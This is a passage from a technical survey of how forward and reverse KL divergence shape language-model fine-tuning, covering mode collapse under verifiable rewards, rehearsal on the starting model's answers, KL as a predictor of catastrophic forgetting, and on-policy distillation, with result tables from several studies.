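| Filtered model | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Near copy | 0.93 | 0.441 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided policy | 0.98 | 1.223 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Always the first answer | 1.00 | 2.303 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model is best in both columns. The near copy comes second at β = 0.1 but last at β = 0.01, behind both the lopsided policy and the policy with no variety. A small β makes differences in KL divergence almost irrelevant, so a small gain in correctness outweighs any loss of variety. If the filtered model is unattainable, the best remaining policy may be one that gives a single safe answer.

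Dymetman argues that language models often face this choice. A model can easily memorise one correct answer, but to reproduce all the correct answers in the right proportions it must coordinate its choices throughout the text. He illustrates the problem with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The nine sequences whose first and last symbols match count as correct. The policy sees only the previous symbol when it chooses the next, so it cannot copy the first symbol to the end unless the middle one is the same. With β = 0.2, 97 per cent of its output consisted of 000, 111 and 222, and with β = 0.1, 97 per cent was 000 alone.

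The policy with the smallest forward KL from the filtered model kept much more variety under the same restriction, but it was correct only about 39 per cent of the time, little better than the reference model's 35 per cent. Minimising forward KL thus avoids collapse here by allowing many wrong answers, which would be a bad trade-off for most users.

A large language model is far more flexible than this policy, but that may not be enough to bring it much closer to the filtered model. Dymetman also tested a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly, and ordinary gradient ascent with a small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the path that training takes also matters.

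Training can narrow a policy even when correct answers earn equal rewards. Suppose each answer has an adjustable score and a probability proportional to e^score. Without a penalty, the gradient raises an answer's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If two correct answers have probabilities 0.4 and 0.1 and the rest are wrong, the average reward is 0.5, so the two scores rise in the ratio 0.20 to 0.05, and the odds between the answers widen from the initial 4 to 1. With a small β, the penalty is too weak to restore the odds before the rarer answer has almost disappeared, after which the policy seldom samples it. Chance can have a similar effect when the probabilities start out equal, which may be why some runs in the test with 1s and 2s settled on the less likely number.

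### Forward KL as rehearsal

Li, Zhou and colleagues used the KL term to preserve what the starting model could do. Before training Llama, they sampled eight responses to each problem from the starting model and classed the problem as easy if at least six were correct, and hard otherwise. On the hard problems, they trained the policy with the reward alone and no penalty. On the easy ones, they used no reward and minimised the forward KL from the starting model, using a response that it had sampled and the checker had accepted. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers. It needs no reference model during training, because the responses are collected beforehand.

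In Dymetman's terms, the filtered model is the target on the easier problems, and the method approaches it by minimising forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues' result about forward penalties does not apply, because it concerns a policy that maximises a reward with the penalty applied on the same problem.

The table gives results for Llama trained on database queries. Spider is a second benchmark of queries, from other databases, and the last column is the average pass@k on six sets of mathematics problems, which were not part of training. Jensen–Shannon refers to a variant that uses that divergence in place of the forward KL. All figures are percentages:

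| Training | Bird, most probable answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On Bird, which resembles the training data, the two directions of KL give almost the same results, and both keep more variety than training without a penalty. On other tasks they differ: forward KL preserves the model's mathematical ability, while the model trained with reverse KL does worse at mathematics than the models trained without a penalty. None of the trained models in the table matches the original model's pass@16 on either set of queries.

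The comparison changes more than the direction of the divergence. The forward term applies only to problems that the model had nearly mastered, and it uses text from the starting model. One variant applied both the reward and the Jensen–Shannon term to all the problems. Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6 per cent, above the starting model's, but the accuracy of the most probable answer fell to 57.4 per cent, below GRPO's. Rehearsing every problem preserves variety but limits learning, so the choice of problems accounts for part of the method's success.

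The *ARMOR* experiments also support using the reference model's own text. Adding one correct response from the reference model to every group of samples was enough to stop the decline in accuracy, which the KL penalty had failed to do in the same setting. The method also trains a mixture of the policy and the reference model instead of the policy alone, which allowed further improvement. Over 200 more steps, Qwen2.5-Math's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 40.6 to 45.8 per cent, and its pass@16 from 60.5 to 62.3.

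Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, looked for a forward-KL method that needs no samples from the target. Their method, DMPO, takes a group of responses from the policy, gives each a target probability based on its reward, and trains the policy's relative preferences within the group to match. It minimises a squared error instead of the forward KL because the gradient of the forward KL can become very large. On hard optimisation puzzles, such as finding short routes, DMPO's solution quality was 43.9 per cent, compared with 40.1 for GRPO. Because DMPO compares only responses that the policy has just produced, it can slow the loss of a solution but cannot bring back one that the policy no longer samples.

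### Results that favour reverse KL

In other experiments, reverse KL does as well or better. In Shah and colleagues' comparison of estimators, K1 in the reward (a reverse KL penalty) led to more correct answers than K3 in the loss (roughly a forward one). *MaD-RL* (2026) trained models to solve problems while spreading their answers over several human or programming languages in set proportions. Forward KL came closest to those proportions when they were equal, and reverse KL came closest when most answers had to be in a few languages. On programming problems, the answers of the model trained with reverse KL had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0059 from the required proportions, compared with 0.0949 for a squared-error objective.

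These findings are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Shah and colleagues measured the share of correct answers, which a policy can raise by abandoning unreliable approaches. Doing so lowers success over many attempts, which is what Li, Zhou and colleagues measured. In *MaD-RL*, the developers chose the target proportions, and sometimes they wanted the policy to concentrate on a few languages.

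The methods called forward KL also differ in where their text comes from. Rehearsal uses responses from the starting model, including kinds of solution that the policy may have stopped producing. K3 in the loss uses the policy's own responses, so once a kind of solution has vanished from them, the penalty can do almost nothing to restore it. A fair test of direction would apply both penalties to the same problems, adjust their strengths until the policies had equal pass@1, and then compare pass@k.

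## KL from the starting model as a predictor of forgetting, 2025–2026

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of existing abilities when a neural network learns something new. For example, a language model that learns to answer chemistry questions may get worse at writing code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises a forward KL from example responses, often causes forgetting. Reinforcement learning usually causes less, even without a KL penalty. In 2025 researchers proposed that the amount of forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point, measured by KL divergence.

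### RL's Razor

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot policy on picking up a can. For each task, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They then tested how well the models had kept their earlier abilities. The language models took six standard tests covering areas such as common sense, instruction following and coding, and the robot policy was tested on opening and closing drawers.

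Models trained with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can learn more by forgetting more, so a single run of each is not enough to compare the methods. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method reached. At equal skill on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old skills, and scores on the old tests hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Models trained with SFT lost old skills on every task, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained on chemistry with SFT.

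Finding the cause required many more runs, so the researchers designed a small task. A three-layer network first learned to classify images of clothing and to label each handwritten digit with a random digit of the same parity (odd or even). It then trained on the digits alone, and any label of the right parity counted as correct. Many different policies were therefore equally good, just as many different texts can answer one question. The researchers measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing.

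For SFT and reinforcement learning alike, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against

average over new-task inputs of KL(start‖trained)

where "start" is the model before fine-tuning. This is a forward KL, and computing it needs no data from the old tasks. A quadratic in this quantity had an R² of 0.96, which means that it accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Other measures of change did worse:

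| Measure of change on the digit task | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start‖trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained‖start) | 0.93 |
| Total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event) | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activity, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The two directions of KL are nearly tied, so this experiment is much better evidence for KL than for one direction of it.

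For the language models, the R² was only 0.71, compared with 0.96 for the digit task. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the figure of 0.96 and calls forgetting directly proportional to the KL divergence, but that figure comes from a quadratic fit to the digit-task results. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit for the language models to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy. That may be right, but the unexplained 29 per cent of the variation could also have other causes.

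### A data set built to minimise KL

A correlation does not show that staying closer to the starting model causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built an SFT data set for the digit task. They took its labels from the distribution closest to the starting model among those that always get the parity right. The natural solution is the starting model restricted to correct answers, which is the filtered model described under verifiable rewards.

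Suppose that for an image of a 4 the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. The filtered model gives each even label 0.2. An ordinary SFT data set might instead label every even digit "0", as one of theirs did. Suppose that training on each data set gets 99 per cent of the way:

| Training labels | Probabilities after training | KL(start‖trained), nats |
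|---|---|---|
| Closest distribution | 0.198 for each even label, 0.002 for each odd one | 0.14 |
| Always "0" | 0.99 for "0", 0.0011 for each other label | 3.6 |

Both networks get the parity right at least 99 per cent of the time, but the second has moved about 25 times as far.

SFT on the distribution closest to the starting model forgot less than reinforcement learning did, and gave the best trade-off of any method tested. In another test on the digits, SFT on labels from a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Reinforcement learning is therefore not inherently better at preserving skills, and the distribution a network learns matters more than the training algorithm.

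The test is weaker evidence that KL itself causes forgetting. Labels close to what the network already produces probably also require smaller changes inside it, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those smaller changes from the effect of a lower KL. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no explanation for how a large shift on the new task damages old skills.

### Reweighting and imitation

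Reinforcement learning reweights responses that the model already produces, whereas SFT raises the probability of whatever its training examples contain. In the mathematics experiment, those examples were correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a different model with a different writing style.

Suppose the starting model gives two correct answers to a problem, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and its other answers are almost all wrong. Restricting it to those two answers raises their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, at a KL(trained‖start) of 0.69 nats. SFT could instead train the model to always give a third correct answer, which the starting model would write once in a million attempts. The resulting policy would also always be right, but its divergence would be 13.8 nats.

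Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in a second way, because it also pushes down the probability of failed responses. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| | Learns from failed responses | Learns from successes only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current responses | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Fixed responses from elsewhere | SimPO | SFT |

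1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new samples at every step. SimPO is related to DPO. The two methods in the top row behaved similarly, reaching a given accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence than the two in the bottom row. The size of the divergence therefore depended on the source of the training text, not on whether the method learned from failures.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem for rewards of 1 or 0, treating training as two alternating steps. The first keeps only the correct samples, which gives the always-correct distribution q with the smallest KL(q‖current policy). The second fits the policy to those samples, which minimises a forward KL. Under certain conditions, this process converges to the policy with the smallest KL(trained‖start) among the always-correct policies the model can represent.

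They acknowledge that neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly. The proof also assumes that each round fits the correct samples almost completely, whereas an ordinary gradient step goes only part of the way. As the discussion of verifiable rewards showed, such steps widen the odds between two correct answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, while the closest policy keeps them at 4 to 1. If training collapsed onto the likelier answer, KL(trained‖start) would be 0.92 nats, still far below 13.8, but KL(start‖trained) would grow without limit as the other answer's probability approached zero. The theorem therefore explains small values of KL(trained‖start), but forgetting correlates most strongly with KL(start‖trained).

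### Selective updates as a rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, found the same advantage but explained it differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level on each set by an average of 10.4 percentage points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO.

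The explicit KL penalty was not the reason, since GRPO's final average accuracy was 59.5 per cent without it and 60.0 per cent with it, although training without it was unstable and needed several restarts. Lai and colleagues point instead to selective updates. GRPO makes no update when all the sampled responses to a question earn the same reward, whereas SFT trains the model towards the given answer every time, even if the model can already produce it or is far from being able to.

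Their comparison is less controlled than that of Shenfeld and colleagues. SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's and learned some tasks better. On questions about medical images, SFT finished at 62.2 per cent and GRPO at 41.3 per cent, so some of GRPO's stability may come from learning less.

Shenfeld and colleagues describe the rival view as learning from negative examples and consider their four-way comparison to refute it. The comparison does show that negative examples are not necessary. But 1–0 Reinforce also makes no update when every sample fails, so selective updates may still be part of the explanation.

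Like Shenfeld and colleagues, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own text, but one of its results is hard to reconcile with the theory. SFT on responses sampled once from the initial model still caused severe forgetting, while drawing new samples at the start of each epoch (pass through the data) reduced it. Correct samples from the initial model come from the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting. Perhaps repeated training on a fixed sample teaches the model those particular responses instead of the distribution they came from.

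### Tests in 2026

Several later results fit the original account. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), SFT on a stronger model's answers lowered a model's score on a mathematics test from 87.6 to 83.6 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.6. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a large Qwen model wrote the SFT examples. A Gemma model trained on them forgot much more broadly than a smaller Qwen model, whose own text was presumably closer to the examples. On a test of graduate-level science, the smaller Qwen model trained by SFT even beat the models trained by reinforcement learning.

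Other studies found exceptions. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, also on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's old skills than SFT did, despite a larger KL divergence from the original model. However, they started reinforcement learning from the SFT model and measured KL on the old tasks, so the result does not directly test the original relation between KL and forgetting. They suggest that the model's internal mechanisms matter more than KL. After reinforcement learning, the model still used 68 per cent of the attention heads (small components of the network) that the original model relied on, compared with 52 per cent after SFT.

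In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) taught models new facts from documents and measured KL on those documents. With news-style passages, the correlations between KL and forgetting ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. With biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation was computed from only six points, and with so few, anything weaker than about 0.81 could easily be due to chance, so the results neither confirm nor refute that KL predicts forgetting.

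The strongest challenge concerns where to measure the divergence. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier studies used old or narrow tasks that models may have met in pretraining. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation and the reading of financial charts. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

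| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 |

GRPO caused less forgetting than SFT, but the model still lost almost 11 points. The KL penalty helped here, but across three model sizes it consistently slowed learning and did not reliably improve final accuracy. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, because the penalty measures KL on the new task, as in InstructGPT, while forgetting happens on the old ones.

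They support the argument with a bound. Let K be the average per-token KL(old‖new) on prompts from an old task, where "old" is the policy before it learned the new one, and let H be the maximum length of a response in tokens. By the chain rule, the divergence for whole responses is HK, and Pinsker's inequality then gives

drop in accuracy on the old task ≤ √(HK/2)

With H = 500 and K = 0.0001 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 16 percentage points. With K = 0.01, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it places no limit on the drop. A small KL on the old task therefore rules out substantial forgetting, but a large KL does not imply forgetting, since a model may reword all its answers and still get them right. This would also be consistent with the result of Rojas Nunez and colleagues.

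Old data are often unavailable, so the paper's method, CPO, instead discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. The theory is that old skills are most sensitive to those changes. CPO kept the measured KL on old tasks considerably lower than GSPO, another variant of GRPO, did.

### On-policy distillation

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own text but gives it little information, often a single reward for a whole response. SFT gives a target for every token, but on someone else's text. On-policy distillation combines the model's own text with a target for every token. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model supplies its own next-token probabilities at each position. As *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out, the student usually minimises

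average over y from the student of Σ KL(student's next token ‖ teacher's next token)

By the chain rule, this is the reverse KL between whole responses. It works like the per-token penalty in RLHF, with the teacher in place of the reference model and no other reward. Minimising the forward KL instead amounts to SFT on the teacher's responses, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) notes. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports matching the reasoning scores the Qwen3 developers achieved with this method, at a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning.

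The teacher can also be the same model with extra information in its prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model learned new facts from a teacher whose prompt contained an article and a worked answer. The student reached 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent when the teacher's prompt contained only the article.

In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found substantial forgetting with a self-distillation method called SDPO, even though its teacher stays fairly close to the student. Training on mathematics raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 32.7 to 56.4 per cent with SDPO and to 44.7 per cent with GRPO. They then trained the models on science, tool use and coding in turn. By the end, SDPO's score in mathematics had fallen to 34.4 per cent, and its score in tool use was 9.9. GRPO finished above the original model in every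 category.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference with an identity. Among all policies with a given success rate, let Q be the closest to the starting model. For any other policy P with the same success rate,

KL(P‖start) = KL(Q‖start) + KL(P‖Q)

If the starting model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and the teacher has seen only the rarer one, the student might end with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.8. Its success rate would be 90 per cent and its divergence from the starting model 1.36 nats. The closest policy with that success rate gives the two answers probabilities of 0.72 and 0.18, and its divergence is 0.37 nats. The other 0.99 nats come from copying the teacher's preference between two equally correct answers. Although the text being corrected is sampled from the student, the teacher still determines what the student is trained towards. The identity implies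 extra forgetting only if forgetting grows with this divergence, which the experiments of 2026 support less consistently than those of 2025.

Padmanabhan and colleagues obtained good retention without training on text the student generated. Their method, DiSC, shows the teacher the earlier part of a document and trains the student, which cannot see that part, to match the teacher's predictions for the next sentence by minimising a forward KL. They compared it with SFT at learning rates chosen to limit the drop in each of three old skills to about 5 points. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly answered 44.2 per cent of questions about the new facts after training with DiSC and 36.3 per cent after SFT.

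Comparisons between forward and reverse KL often change the target distribution as well as the direction. In the theory of *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), minimising forward KL on new data alone drives the old behaviour's probability to zero, while minimising reverse KL preserves it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the reverse-KL target already includes the old behaviour. If a fraction λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the forward-KL optimum also keeps it, with probability λ.
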